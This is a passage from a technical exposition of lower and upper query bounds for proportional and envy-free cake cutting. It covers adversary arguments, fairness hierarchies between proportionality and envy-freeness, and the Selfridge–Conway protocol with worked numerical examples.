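To see why, suppose the agent in the table gets the cake from 1/3 to 0.7. Only one active interval lies completely inside her share, so the share's guaranteed value is 0.2. The interval from 1/2 to 3/4 is worth 0.3, so the share is not critical. The adversary declares that all 0.3 lies between 0.7 and 0.75. The agent's share is then worth exactly 0.2, and whoever holds the stretch from 0.7 to 0.75 has at least 0.3 by her measure. If several agents hold parts of that stretch, the adversary puts all the value into one agent's part.

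The general proof follows the same steps. If an agent's share is not critical, the adversary moves the value of every active interval that lies partly inside the share to the part outside it. This reduces the share to its guaranteed value. Some active interval is worth more than that, so it cannot lie completely inside the share. At least one other agent holds a piece of this interval, and the adversary puts the interval's whole value in that piece. The first agent now envies the other agent, and every answer she gave is still correct.

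A share must be critical to be envy-free, but this is not sufficient. If the agent in the table gets the cake from 0 to 1/3, worth 0.3 to her, her share is critical because no active interval is worth more. But if another agent gets everything from 1/2 to 1, worth 0.5 to her, she is still envious. The proof compares her share with only one active interval at a time, although another agent may hold several, so it may undercount the queries she has to answer.

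### Uniform answers

If the adversary always answers as though valuations were uniform, each active interval is worth its length. A thin share, one of width at most 2/n, therefore has a guaranteed value of at most 2/n, and it can be critical only if no active interval is longer than 2/n. It takes at least n/2 intervals that short to cover the cake. An agent who has answered at most n/4 − 1 queries has at most n/2 − 1 active intervals, so at least one is longer than 2/n, and a thin share cannot be critical for that agent.

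As in the proof of Edmonds and Pruhs, at least half the agents get thin shares. Each of these agents must have answered at least n/4 queries. Answers from one agent reveal nothing about the others, so the protocol must query each of them separately, which takes at least n²/8 queries in total.

Suppose there are 40 agents. After nine queries, an agent has at most 19 active intervals, so the longest has length at least 1/19. A thin share has width at most 1/20, so no thin share is critical yet. At least 20 agents get thin shares, and each needs at least ten queries, which makes at least 200 queries altogether.

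A lower bound of 200 queries for 40 agents does not show that envy-freeness needs more queries than proportionality, because halving takes 216. The same adversary gives a better constant because uniform valuations fit all its answers. Under uniform valuations, an envy-free division must give every agent a share of length exactly 1/n. No share then has a guaranteed value above 1/n, so no active interval may be longer than 1/n, and every agent needs at least n active intervals. That takes at least (n−1)/2 queries per agent. With 40 agents, all of them, rather than only half, need at least 20 queries each, which makes 800 in total. Even with eight agents, the 32 queries required exceed the 24 that halving uses for proportionality.

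### Why uniform answers stop at n²

An adversary whose answers always match a uniform valuation cannot force more than about n² queries. A protocol can start by asking every agent for her value of each of the first n−1 slices of width 1/n. If all the answers are 1/n, it gives each agent one slice and stops, having used n(n−1) queries, or 1,560 for 40 agents. If any answer differs, it switches to another method.

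Procaccia's proof sets a separate problem for each agent, which makes the counting easy but, he wrote, "seems to hinder any attempts to raise the bound above n²". He thought the true number of queries was probably higher and suggested considering several agents' shares together, since giving a piece to one agent restricts the valuations under which another is content. Aziz, Brânzei, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the number is higher in *Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, which established that deterministic protocols need on the order of n³ queries.

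### Hiding the envy before the protocol starts

Procaccia's adversary decides where the value really lies only after seeing the division, so his proof does not cover randomised protocols. Even so, randomness does not get an envy-free protocol below n². In *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division*, Farhadi and Hajiaghayi consider protocols that produce an envy-free division with probability at least p on every input. They prove that the expected number of queries on uniform valuations is at least

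max{ n(np−1)/2, n²p/4 − 1 }.

The bound covers all runs, including those that fail. It holds even if the protocol can cut the final shares anywhere, and into any number of pieces, without first querying the cutting points.

The hard inputs are almost uniform. The construction joins the two ends of the cake to form a circle and picks a random point on it. A narrow bump of width h surrounds this point, and a wider arc of width w, slightly more than 1/n, surrounds the bump. One agent, also chosen at random, values cake in the bump about 1.5 times as much as ordinary cake. To compensate, she values cake throughout the arc slightly less, so that the arc's total value is exactly w. All the other agents value the cake uniformly.

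With 40 agents, w could be 0.026, just above 1/40, and h could be 0.0001. The selected agent's value per unit of width is then as follows.

| Part of the cake | Width | Value per unit of width |
|---|---|---|
| the bump | 0.0001 | 1.498 |
| the rest of the arc | 0.0259 | 0.998 |
| outside the arc | 0.974 | 1 |

### Why a query rarely finds the bump

If both ends of a queried interval lie outside the arc, the interval contains either the whole arc or none of it. The whole arc is worth the same as under a uniform valuation, so the answer is also the same. A query can reveal something only if it goes to the selected agent, which has probability 1/n, and has an end inside the arc. Each of the two ends falls inside the arc with probability w, so at least one does with probability at most 2w. The chance that a query reveals something is therefore at most 2w/n, which is close to 2/n². With 40 agents,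 that is about 1 in 800.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help the protocol. If we fix the results of all its coin tosses and run it on uniform valuations, we get a fixed list of queries. We choose the agent and the position of the bump only after this list is fixed. If no query on the list detects the bump, running the protocol on the altered valuation produces the same answers and the same division. The probability of detection is therefore at most about 2/n² times the length of the list.

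Now suppose that the protocol does not detect the bump. On uniform valuations a correct division gives everyone a share of length 1/n. One of these shares contains the bump, provided that no boundary between shares runs through it. If the selected agent does not own that share, she envies the agent who does. The bump adds h/2 to her value for the other agent's share. The slightly lower value of the arc takes something away, but at most h/(2w) per unit of width, on a share whose width is only 1/n. Her envy is therefore at least

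(h/2) · (1 − 1/(nw)),

which is positive because w is more than 1/n. With the numbers above, it is about 0.000002. The arc has to be wider than 1/n for this reason. If it had exactly the width of a share, one agent's share could coincide with the arc, and the gain from the bump would cancel out.

So the protocol can succeed in only two ways. Either it detects the bump, or the selected agent happens to own it, which has a probability of 1/n. Write Q for the number of queries on uniform valuations. When w approaches 1/n, this gives

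p ≤ 1/n + (2/n²) · E[Q],

and solving for E[Q] yields n(np−1)/2, the first term of the formula. With 40 agents and a protocol that always succeeds, the expected number of queries is at least 780, almost the same as the 800 for deterministic protocols.

The second term covers protocols that rarely succeed. Once p is 1/n or less, the first term is zero or negative, because the selected agent owns the bump often enough by luck. For this case, Farhadi and Hajiaghayi give two agents the same bump. They cannot both own it, so luck no longer helps. However, a query is now twice as likely to go to an altered agent, which doubles the probability of detection to about 4/n². The resulting term is n²p/4 − 1, where the 1 allows for a run that ends with an illegal query.

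| Success probability p, 40 agents | n(np−1)/2 | n²p/4 − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 399 |
| 0.5 | 380 | 199 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 39 |
| 0.04 | 12 | 15 |

A bound proportional to p is the most one can expect, because any protocol can stop without making any queries in a fraction 1−p of its runs. This reduces its average number of queries by the same fraction.

The bump must be narrow for two reasons. First, a boundary of the division might run through it. Each division has finitely many boundaries, though possibly an enormous number, so a sufficiently narrow bump avoids them all with probability as close to 1 as we like. Second, a division that was unfair under uniform valuations might become fair under the altered ones. The bump changes any comparison between two shares by at most h, so this can happen only if the unfairness was smaller than h, which also becomes as unlikely as we like as h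 shrinks. The width can be fixed before the protocol tosses its first coin, so the argument doesn't need an opponent who waits to see the division.

In these inputs, every agent's value per unit of width stays between 1/2 and 3/2. The quadratic lower bound therefore holds even when all agents value every part of the cake about equally and the protocol knows this in advance.

Envy-freeness is also harder than proportionality when protocols may use randomness. Randomised envy-free protocols need at least order n² queries, whereas halving, which is deterministic, achieves proportionality with O(n log n). It is still open how much harder envy-freeness is, since the best upper bound, which Aziz and colleagues achieve without randomness, is of order n³.

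### Chores, and cake that only some agents want

The same bound holds for chores, where an agent envies anyone whose share is less work by her measure. The proof is the same except that the bump becomes a dip. The selected agent finds the work in a narrow stretch about half as unpleasant as usual and the work in the surrounding arc slightly more unpleasant. She envies whoever gets the dip, unless she gets it herself. For 40 agents dividing chores, a protocol that always succeeds again needs at least 780 queries in expectation.

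Farhadi and Hajiaghayi show that, for three or more agents, no function of n bounds the expected number of queries when parts of the cake are good for some agents and bad for others. This holds even if the protocol only has to succeed with some small fixed probability, and even if each agent tolerates a fixed factor of envy. In their instances, every agent values the whole cake at 1, but this total may be the sum of a very large positive amount and a very large negative one. The construction keeps a last stretch of cake that every acceptable division has to split, and moves the start of this stretch beyond the points the protocol queries. The result does not rule out a protocol that stops on every input, and it leaves open the case where the positive and negative amounts themselves have a known limit.

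### The first step above proportionality

Proportional division takes n log n queries and envy-free division takes at least n², so the number of queries must rise somewhere between the two. Mehra and Psomas looked for that point using a series of conditions that lead from proportionality to envy-freeness. In these conditions, an agent forms a group with some of the others. If the group has s members, their shares together must be worth at least 1/(n−s+1) to her, as if the group were one party in a proportional division with the n−s agents outside it.

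A division is CHB-k (for "complement harmonically bounded") if this holds for every agent and every group of up to k members that includes her. For k = 1 the condition is proportionality. For k = 2 it also requires that her own share and any one other share are together worth at least 1/(n−1) to her.

With three agents this means at least 1/2. In the earlier example of a proportional division with envy, agent 1 valued the three shares at 1/3, 2/3 and 0. Her own share and the worthless one add up to only 1/3, so the division is not CHB-2. If she valued the shares at 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 instead, her own share and the smaller of the other two would add up to exactly 1/2, which is enough. She would still envy the agent whose share she values at 1/2, so even the strongest condition in the hierarchy is weaker than envy-freeness.

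Finding a CHB-2 division already takes at least n(n−1)/2 queries. The proof again uses uniform answers and active intervals. Proportionality requires each share to have a guaranteed value of at least 1/n. Under uniform answers, a share's guaranteed value cannot exceed its width, and the widths add up to 1. Each share therefore has a width of exactly 1/n and consists entirely of its owner's active intervals, so the answers imply that it is worth exactly 1/n to her.

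CHB-2 then requires her to assign every other share a value of at least 1/(n−1) − 1/n = 1/(n(n−1)). If one of those shares did not completely contain any of her active intervals, the adversary could move all the value out of that share and make it worthless to her. So she needs at least one active interval in each of the n shares, which takes at least (n−1)/2 queries.

With 40 agents, an agent only has to value each other share at 1/1,560, far less than the 1/40 for her own, but the protocol has to establish this separately for each of the 39 other shares. A proportional division can be confirmed without this step. When all answers are uniform, one Eval query per agent about the slice she will receive is enough, for a total of 40 queries. Envy-freeness requires more queries because the protocol must also establish something about how each agent values everyone else's share.

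### Climbing the rest of the ladder

Mehra and Psomas also give a protocol that achieves the highest level, CHB-n, with O(n⁴) queries. For 30 agents, the protocol invents ten more with arbitrary valuations and divides the cake into 40 pieces of nearly equal value, so that every agent values every piece at between 1/60 and 1/30. This division uses an earlier method of Simina Brânzei and Peter Bro Miltersen and takes nearly all the queries. The protocol then lays out 30 of the pieces and combines the other ten into a reserve.

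The next steps resemble last diminisher. In each round, every remaining agent picks her favourite of the pieces laid out and marks the reserve so that the part to the left of her mark, together with that piece, is worth exactly 1/30 to her. The agent with the leftmost mark takes her favourite piece and the part of the reserve to the left of her mark, then leaves. The others value that piece at no more than their own favourites, and her part of the reserve ends at or before their marks, so they value her share at 1/30 or less. The last agent gets everything that remains, which is worth at least 1/30 to her.

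At the end, every agent values its own share at 1/30 or more and every other share at 1/60 or more. Each member of a group of s agents therefore values the group's combined share at (s+1)/60 or more. For groups of up to 29 agents, this is at least the required 1/(31−s). A group of all 30 holds the whole cake, which meets the requirement of 1.

When Mehra and Psomas published their protocol in 2025, no polynomial upper bound was known for envy-freeness, so the CHB conditions looked much easier to achieve. Aziz and colleagues have since closed that gap with an envy-free protocol that uses O(n³) queries. Every envy-free division is also CHB-n, so the number of queries needed for each condition from CHB-2 upwards is now known to lie between n² and n³, up to constant factors.

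### Comparing only with neighbours

People seldom compare themselves with everybody. In a large organisation, an employee may care about her colleagues' offices but not strangers' offices. Local proportionality models this with a network of agents, where a division is locally proportional if every agent values her own share at least as much as the average of her neighbours' shares.

If everyone is connected to everyone else, this is ordinary proportionality. In other networks, neither condition implies the other. Suppose agent 2 is connected to agents 1 and 3, who are not connected to each other. Agent 2 values the cake evenly, agent 1 values only the leftmost quarter, and agent 3 values only the rightmost quarter. If agent 1 gets the cake from 0 to 1/12, agent 2 gets 1/12 to 3/4, and agent 3 gets the rest, they value their own shares at 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The division is proportional, but agent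 1 values her only neighbour's share at 2/3.

Conversely, agent 1 could get the cake from 0 to 1/16, agent 2 the cake from 1/4 to 3/4, and agent 3 the rest. Agent 1 then has 1/4 by her own measure, less than a proportional share. But her neighbour holds nothing she values, so the division is locally proportional for her. It is also locally proportional for the other two.

Tucker-Foltz (2021), in *Thou Shalt Covet The Average Of Thy Neighbors' Cakes*, proved that finding a locally proportional division takes on the order of n² queries for some networks. The adversary again gives uniform answers, so the difficulty must come from the network. Most agents are in two equal groups, left and right, and each agent on the left is connected to a random half of the right group. A few other agents are connected to everyone.

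Under uniform valuations, all shares in a connected network must have the same length. Otherwise some agent has a share no longer than any neighbour's and shorter than at least one, so the average of her neighbours' shares is above her own. Each agent therefore values her share at exactly the average of her neighbours' shares. If the cake held by her neighbours has a boundary at a point that none of her queries involved, the adversary can move a little value across it into their cake, which raises their average above the value of her own share. Each boundary must therefore appear in one of her queries, and a query covers at most two.

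The random connections make many boundaries unavoidable. If the right-hand agents are sorted by where their shares begin and paired off in that order, then for a typical left-hand agent about half of the pairs contain one neighbour and one non-neighbour. Each such pair forces a boundary between cake that counts for her and cake that does not. A particular arrangement of the shares might give a few left-hand agents few boundaries, but the probability that it does so for half of them is very small. For large n, this probability multiplied by the number of possible arrangements is still less than 1, so some network forces many boundaries in every arrangement.

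The explicit bound is 8⌊(n−1)/32⌋², which is 7,688 for 1,024 agents. This is less than the 10,240 queries that halving needs for proportionality. The estimate in the proof guarantees a suitable network only for groups of more than about 900. The result shows that the required number of queries grows faster for envy-freeness than for proportionality, but it does not separate the two at any size that an actual division is likely to have.

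Envy-freeness implies local proportionality in every network, so the O(n³) envy-free protocol also guarantees local proportionality. As Tucker-Foltz points out, a better lower bound for local proportionality would therefore also hold for envy-freeness. However, the cubic lower bound for envy-freeness does not apply to local proportionality or CHB-2, and both might still be possible with close to n² queries.

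### A strengthening that no bounded protocol can meet

Asking for slightly more than CHB-2 leads to a much bigger jump. Mehra and Psomas define a second ladder, in which each member of a group of s agents must value the group's combined shares at s/n or more. The first step is again proportionality. The second, CLB-2 ("complement linearly bounded"), requires that an agent's own share and any other share together be worth at least 2/n to her, compared with 1/(n−1) for CHB-2. With 40 agents, the requirement rises from 1/39 to 1/20.

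No bounded protocol finds such divisions for three or more agents. For four agents, suppose agents 1 and 2 have one valuation and agents 3 and 4 have another. The shares of agents 1 and 3 must together be worth at least 1/2 by both valuations, and so must the shares of agents 2 and 4. These two parts make up the whole cake, so each is worth exactly 1/2 by both valuations. Robertson and Webb had shown in their textbook that no bounded protocol can find a piece worth exactly 1/2 by two different valuations.

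Envy-freeness does not imply CLB-2. If one of four agents values the shares at 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0 and receives one of the first three, she envies nobody, but her share and the worthless one add up to 1/3 instead of 1/2. For groups of at least half the agents (rounded up), the condition does imply envy-freeness, and for the largest groups it is equivalent to super envy-freeness. It follows that no bounded protocol can guarantee a super envy-free division, although one exists for all valuations.

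The impossibility depends on exactness. If the division must be proportional but the shares outside a larger group may exceed their limit by a factor of 1+δ, Mehra and Psomas find such a division with on the order of n⁶/δ queries, up to logarithmic factors. Envy-freeness compares shares with one another and doesn't require any share to have an exact value, so a bounded protocol can exist without this allowance.

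## Envy-free division without randomness: at least n³ queries

For 40 agents, the uniform answers of Procaccia's adversary force at least 800 queries, and a protocol that asks every agent about 39 slices of width 1/40 can stop after 1,560. These numbers differ by about a factor of two because the adversary reveals more than the protocol asks for. If it answers only what is asked, the lower bound rises to 1,560.

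Under uniform valuations, every share in an envy-free division has length exactly 1/n. Treat one agent's values for the n shares as n unknowns. The protocol knows that they add up to 1, and each of her answers gives it one more equation about her valuation. If these equations do not imply that another share is worth exactly as much to her as her own, the adversary can move a little value around so that all her answers stay correct but she slightly prefers that share. This is always possible because every stretch of cake has some value to start with. The equations must therefore imply that all n shares are worth the same to her. Determining n unknowns takes n equations, and only one comes from the total, so her answers must supply the other n−1.

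So every agent must answer at least n−1 queries, and when the answers are uniform, exactly n(n−1) queries are needed. Proving a higher bound requires different inputs.

### Finding a fair division and checking one

Replacing the uniform valuations with some other fixed set does not help. Every set of valuations has an envy-free division of the cake into n connected shares, so a designer can build the division for one particular set into the protocol. The protocol first asks each agent for her values of n−1 of the shares, and the last value follows from the total. If no agent envies another, it outputs the division. Otherwise it switches to a slower method that works for all valuations.

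In the three-agent example from the beginning, agent 1 values the left, middle and right thirds of the cake at 1/3, 2/3 and 0, and agents 2 and 3 value the cake evenly. Giving agent 1 the middle third, agent 2 the left and agent 3 the right is envy-free, and six Eval queries are enough to confirm this. For 40 agents, 1,560 queries are enough for any valuations the designer foresaw.

No single input is therefore hard for every protocol, and an adversary can force more than n(n−1) queries only by choosing the valuations to suit the protocol. The adversary also needs many inputs to choose from. If at least one of M fixed connected divisions is envy-free for every input in a family, a protocol can try the divisions one after another with at most M·n(n−1) queries, which is 15,600 for 40 agents and ten divisions. A family can thus force n³ queries only if the number of divisions it requires grows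 at least in proportion to n.

Checking whether a division into connected shares is envy-free takes at most n(n−1) queries, so any need for more than n² queries comes from having to find the division. Proportional division has a similar but smaller gap, since checking a division takes one query per agent and finding one takes on the order of n log n.

This also explains why Procaccia's separate tasks for each agent could not prove a lower bound above n². Each task is to determine whether one agent's answers guarantee that she is content with a given share, and n−1 answers can always settle that for a connected division. Procaccia suggested considering several agents' shares at once, but he foresaw that an adversary who keeps setting one agent's valuation so that she envies another may over-constrain the valuations, until no valuation is consistent with all the adversary's commitments.

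### A cubic bound announced in 2017

In 2016, Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found the first bounded envy-free protocol for any number of agents. A year later, they announced a lower bound of order n³ in a footnote to an article in *SIGecom Exchanges*, a newsletter on economics and computation. The abstract of Mackenzie's doctoral thesis, *Upper bounds for cake cutting*, repeats the bound in the University of New South Wales repository. *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* notes that the public version of the thesis leaves out the proof, and therefore treats the announcement separately from the bounds it considers proved.

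Mackenzie and Aziz have since also given Procaccia's n² as the general lower bound, Mackenzie in *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026), from October 2026, and Aziz a month later in *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026). Neither paper explains what became of the cubic proof, and little should be inferred from that omission.

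The missing proof probably mattered less at the time than it would now. In 2017 the best protocol's query bound was a tower of six n's (n^n^n^n^n^n), so the difference between n² and n³ was negligible by comparison. By November 2026 Aziz had a deterministic protocol with O(n⁶ log n) queries, and the main question had become the exact power of n.

The answer came within weeks, in *Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting*. The paper's record names Ye as author, and its eleven listed contributors include Aziz, Mackenzie and Procaccia. According to Gasarch, the contributors used OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra and intentionally gave the text no human authorship, though it lists its human sources. They plan to publish a human-written version with further results within a few months.

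### A digit hidden in tiny transfers

Every deterministic envy-free protocol needs Ω(n³) queries in the worst case. This theorem holds even if shares may consist of arbitrarily many intervals, and even if all valuations have smooth densities arbitrarily close to uniform.

Ye's abstract outlines the construction. The adversary starts from nearly uniform valuations and assigns each of several groups of agents a hidden base-B digit, which can take B values. The adversary encodes each digit in tiny transfers of value, and any correct protocol must use Ω(n²) queries on a group before it can determine that group's digit.

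The size of a transfer can hide a digit. In a simplified example, one of 40 agents values the cake evenly, except that 7 millionths of value have moved from her 12th slice of width 1/40 to her 13th. Measured in millionths, this transfer encodes the base-10 digit 7.

| Query to this agent | Answer without the transfer | Answer with the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| value from 0 to 0.275 (slices 1 to 11) | 0.275 | 0.275 |
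| value from 0 to 0.3 (slices 1 to 12) | 0.3 | 0.299993 |
| value from 0 to 0.325 (slices 1 to 13) | 0.325 | 0.325 |

As with the bump and its arc in the randomised bound, the transfer changes a query's answer only if one of the query's ends lies inside the two slices. But if the protocol gave this agent her 12th slice and somebody else the 13th, the transfer would make her envious by 14 millionths, which exact envy-freeness forbids.

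In this simple version, however, the digit is too easy to find. One query at 0.3 reveals it, and a protocol that doesn't know where to look can ask about all 39 boundaries between slices. That takes n−1 queries per agent, which is Procaccia's bound again. Ye's transfers must be much better hidden, because n−1 queries to every member of a small group do not reveal the digit. The outline gives the bound of Ω(n²) queries for each group, but not the arrangement of transfers that achieves it.

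The outline does make clear that the difficulty is of a different kind from that in the hidden-order instances for proportional division. Each answer in those instances could distinguish only three cases, whereas a single answer here can contain a digit in any base, as the second row of the table shows. In Ye's construction, the queries are needed to reach a question whose answer contains the digit.

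### Why the valuations are nearly uniform

Ye's theorem shows that exact envy-free division needs on the order of n³ queries even when the protocol knows in advance that every agent's value per unit of width is between 0.99 and 1.01 everywhere and changes smoothly along the cake. The bound therefore holds even when agents have nearly the same tastes and no agent's value is concentrated in narrow places, as it was in the hard inputs for proportional division.

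Because these valuations are so close to uniform, the theorem is also best read as a statement about exact envy-freeness. If the protocol hands out 40 slices of equal width without making any queries, every agent values every slice at between 0.02475 and 0.02525, so nobody envies anybody by more than 0.0005. The theorem allows densities as close to uniform as one likes, so the envy in such a division can be as small as one likes. These inputs therefore don't show how hard it is to get close to envy-freeness. All n³ queries go into removing the last trace of envy, which is probably worth very little to heirs dividing an estate.

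### Adding up the groups

If each of g groups takes Ω(n²) queries, the total is Ω(g·n²), so g must grow in proportion to n for this bound to reach n³. If the groups do not overlap, their average size must therefore stay bounded as the number of agents grows. For example, 40 agents might form 10 groups of four, and 4,000 agents might form 1,000 groups of four.

This addition works only if the protocol has to deal with each group separately. Suppose that the same queries could reveal several digits. The bounds for the individual groups would then all refer to the same n² queries, and the total might be no larger than the cost of a single group. Two conditions are enough to prevent this:

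- Each agent belongs to one group only. A query goes to one agent and its answer depends on her valuation alone, so it counts towards one group.
- The digits are independent. Knowing one group's digit, or even all of the others, then gives no hint about the next.

Procaccia's proof adds up queries in the same way, but over single agents instead of groups. It has n tasks that each take on the order of n queries, whereas Ye's proof has on the order of n tasks that each take on the order of n² queries. The extra factor comes from making several agents share a task, much as Procaccia had suggested. Sharing a task means that the protocol cannot finish with one member of the group while the others' answers are still open, not that any one query informs the protocol about several agents.

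There are also too many possible inputs for a protocol to rely on trying a short list of prepared divisions one by one. With ten groups and base 10, there are ten billion combinations of digits.

### Where determinism comes in

The theorem covers only deterministic protocols, although Gasarch writes that "any protocol" must use Ω(n³) queries. As in the other adversary proofs, determinism lets the adversary leave a digit undecided until the protocol's queries force a choice. A randomized protocol may make different queries when it is run again on the finished valuations, and find the digits sooner.

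To cover randomised protocols with Yao's principle, one would have to draw the digits in advance and show that every correct deterministic protocol needs on the order of n³ queries on average. The existing randomised bound of order n² counts the queries a protocol makes when all agents value the cake evenly. Since n(n−1) queries are always enough on that input, counting them there cannot give a bound above n². An n³ proof would have to count queries on the altered valuations instead.

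Randomness could therefore save up to a factor of n in exact envy-free division. The deterministic theorem does not rule this out, and random choices help in the related task of finding a thin rich piece of cake.

### Limits on the design of protocols

Ye's paper also contains a deterministic protocol with O(n³) queries, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor. Without randomness, later exact envy-free protocols can improve only that factor. A better constant could still be a large practical gain, since the order of growth alone doesn't determine how many queries are needed for, say, 40 agents.

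On the hardest inputs, the average agent has to answer on the order of n² queries, compared with about log₂ n in the halving protocol for proportional division. A protocol that interviews each agent once, asking a number of questions proportional to the number of shares, therefore cannot work for all valuations, however it chooses them.

The bound also implies that the average number of queries per comparison between an agent and someone she might envy must grow at least in proportion to n. There are n(n−1) such comparisons, so if a constant number of queries could settle each one permanently, a protocol would need only O(n²) queries in total. Ye's protocol achieves an average proportional to n.

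Many protocols keep a table of agents' values so that they can compute anyone's value of any piece without further queries. Whenever Mackenzie and Suzuki's protocol creates a new boundary in the cake, it asks all n agents to evaluate the cake up to that point. Aziz's protocol keeps similar records. Each boundary then takes about n queries, so a deterministic protocol that works this way must create at least on the order of n² boundaries on some inputs to meet the n³ lower bound. Since every cake has an envy-free division with only n−1 cuts, nearly all of these boundaries serve the search and need not appear in a division with the fewest cuts.

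The same calculation gives a lower bound on Cut queries alone, if agents may evaluate the cake only at points that earlier Cut queries have returned. After k Cut queries there are k such points, and once each of the n agents has reported her value up to each point, further evaluations give no new information. The protocol can therefore make at most about nk useful queries, Cut and evaluation queries combined. Since it needs on the order of n³, k must be at least of order n². Aziz's protocol can follow this rule without exceeding its query bound, so the rule does not exclude the kind of protocol that designers build.

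For proportional division, this calculation divides n log n by n, which gives a lower bound of only log n Cut queries. When evaluations are free, a deterministic protocol can divide a cake proportionally with O(n) Cut queries, but it needs at least on the order of n² Cut queries to divide one without envy.

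## Envy-free protocols: from no bound to n³ queries

The protocols that brought envy-free division down to O(n³) queries all build on a method for three agents from the early 1960s. According to Gasarch, John Selfridge found it first and John Conway later found it independently. It divides most of the cake without envy, and one agent would not envy another even if the other received the entire remainder.

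### Three agents and a safe leftover

Aziz uses the following valuations as an example. Each agent's value is spread evenly within each third of the cake. Each row has its own unit, because envy depends only on how each agent values the pieces relative to one another.

| Agent | Left third | Middle third | Right third | Right third after trimming | Trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
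| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5/2 | 5/2 |

Selfridge and Conway's protocol starts as follows:

1. Agent 1 cuts the cake into three pieces she values equally, which here are the thirds.
2. Agent 2 trims her favourite piece until it ties with her second favourite. She values the right third at 4 and the middle third at 2, so she cuts off the first half of the right third. The protocol sets this trimming aside.
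3. Agent 3 takes her favourite piece, the shortened right third.
4. Agent 2 chooses next, but she must take the shortened piece if agent 3 has left it. Here she takes the middle third.
5. Agent 1 gets the last piece, the left third.

At this point, no agent envies another. Agent 3 chose first. Agent 2 had two equal favourites after trimming, and agent 3 could take only one of them. Under the rule in step 4, agent 1 never gets the trimmed piece, so she always gets a whole third, and she values no piece more than that.

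The trimming still has to be divided. Agent 1 values it at 1/2 and agent 3's shortened piece at 1/2, which together make up one of her original thirds, so she would not envy agent 3 even if agent 3 got the entire trimming. Agent 2, who did not get the shortened piece, now cuts the trimming into three parts she values equally, and the agents choose parts in the order 3, 1, 2. The division is envy-free because agent 3 chooses first, agent 1 chooses before agent 2 and would not envy agent 3 in any case, and agent 2 values all the parts equally.

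| Agent | Her value of agent 1's share | of agent 2's share | of agent 3's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/6 | 7/6 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 5/3 | 8/3 | 8/3 |
| 3 | 11/6 | 17/6 | 10/3 |

The protocol makes at most five cuts. *An Improved Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents* (Amanatidis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2018) states that it uses at most 14 queries. Steps 1 to 5 take eight of them, and dividing the trimming takes the other six.

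### Domination

Later papers call agent 1's position towards agent 3 domination. Suppose a protocol has handed out some of the cake without envy, giving agent i the share Xᵢ, and R is the cake left over. Agent i dominates agent j if

vᵢ(Xᵢ) − vᵢ(Xⱼ) ≥ vᵢ(R).

The left side is her advantage over agent j. If it is at least her value for the leftover R, agent j could receive all of R without making her envious. In the example, agent 1's advantage over agent 3 is 1 − 1/2, which equals her value for the trimming, so she dominates agent 3. Agents 2 and 3 dominate nobody. Agent 2's largest advantage is 1, but she values the trimming at 2. Agent 3's largest advantage is 3/2, but she values the trimming at 5/2.

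Domination lasts if the protocol keeps dividing parts of the leftover without envy, because each such division shrinks the leftover and never reduces an agent's advantages. Once everyone outside some group dominates everyone inside it, the outsiders can leave with what they have. The group's members then divide the leftover among themselves, which is the same problem with fewer agents.

An agent who cuts soon dominates another agent. She cuts the leftover into n pieces she values equally, and the others trim some of these and share them out as above. Her advantage over the holder of a trimmed piece is the value she places on what was trimmed from it. The trimmings form the new leftover and come from at most n−1 pieces, so at least one of these advantages is at least 1/(n−1) of the new leftover. Each time the same agent cuts again, the leftover's value to her falls to at most (n−2)/n of what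 it was. With four agents, each round at least halves the leftover, so an advantage of a third of the leftover becomes domination after at most two more rounds.

This is often not enough for any agent to leave. If agent 1 dominates only agent 2, agent 2 only agent 3, and agent 3 only agent 1, there is no group such that every agent outside it dominates every agent in it. Some agent must then come to dominate a particular other agent, and her advantage over that agent may be arbitrarily small.

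Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published the first envy-free protocol for any number of agents in 1995. It looks for an advantage, however small, and then keeps dividing the leftover until it is worth less than that advantage. If each round halves the leftover, an advantage of a millionth takes 20 rounds and one of a trillionth takes 40. The protocol always ends, but even with four agents no fixed number of cuts is enough for all valuations. Protocols by Robertson and Webb and by Oleg Pikhurko have the same drawback.

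Gasarch recalls that in 1990 he and two others, about half of the people then working on the problem, believed that no bounded protocol existed, and two of them tried to prove it. A proof would have established a stronger lower bound than any function of n.

### Where the tower came from

A quarter of a century later, Aziz and Mackenzie (2015) gave the first bounded protocol for four agents in *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents*. Amanatidis and colleagues simplified it and reduced the number of queries by a factor of about 3.4, to 61 Cut queries and 110 evaluations. In 2016 Aziz and Mackenzie extended their protocol to any number of agents.

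They avoid Brams and Taylor's endless shrinking by letting agents exchange pieces. Suppose agent 1 values agent 2's piece almost as much as her own, so her advantage is tiny. There may be a third piece that agent 1 values much less than her own but agent 2 values almost as much as her current piece. If agent 2 takes that piece instead, agent 1 gets a large advantage over her, and a little of the leftover cake can make up for agent 2's loss. Other agents may also have to switch pieces so that everyone still holds one.

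But each partial allocation allows only one such exchange. One pair of agents may need a certain piece to go to agent 2, while another pair needs the same piece to go to agent 4. Aziz and Mackenzie's protocol therefore produces a vast number of partial allocations, so that different exchanges can take place in different ones. *Cutting Down the Tower*, the September 2026 paper by Qilin Ye and Yannan Bai, attributes the size of the query bound to this number. The number of partial allocations may reach a tower of four n's before any agent can leave, and the query bound is a tower of six. With four agents, a tower of just three fours is 4²⁵⁶, or about 10¹⁵⁴.

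In 2023, Georgy Sokolov modified the protocol and analysed its two main subroutines more closely. His bound is roughly n to the power 8n², which for ten agents is about 10⁸⁰⁰, ignoring lower-order terms. This is still useless in practice, but the bound is no longer a tower of exponents.

### Throwing scarce allocations away

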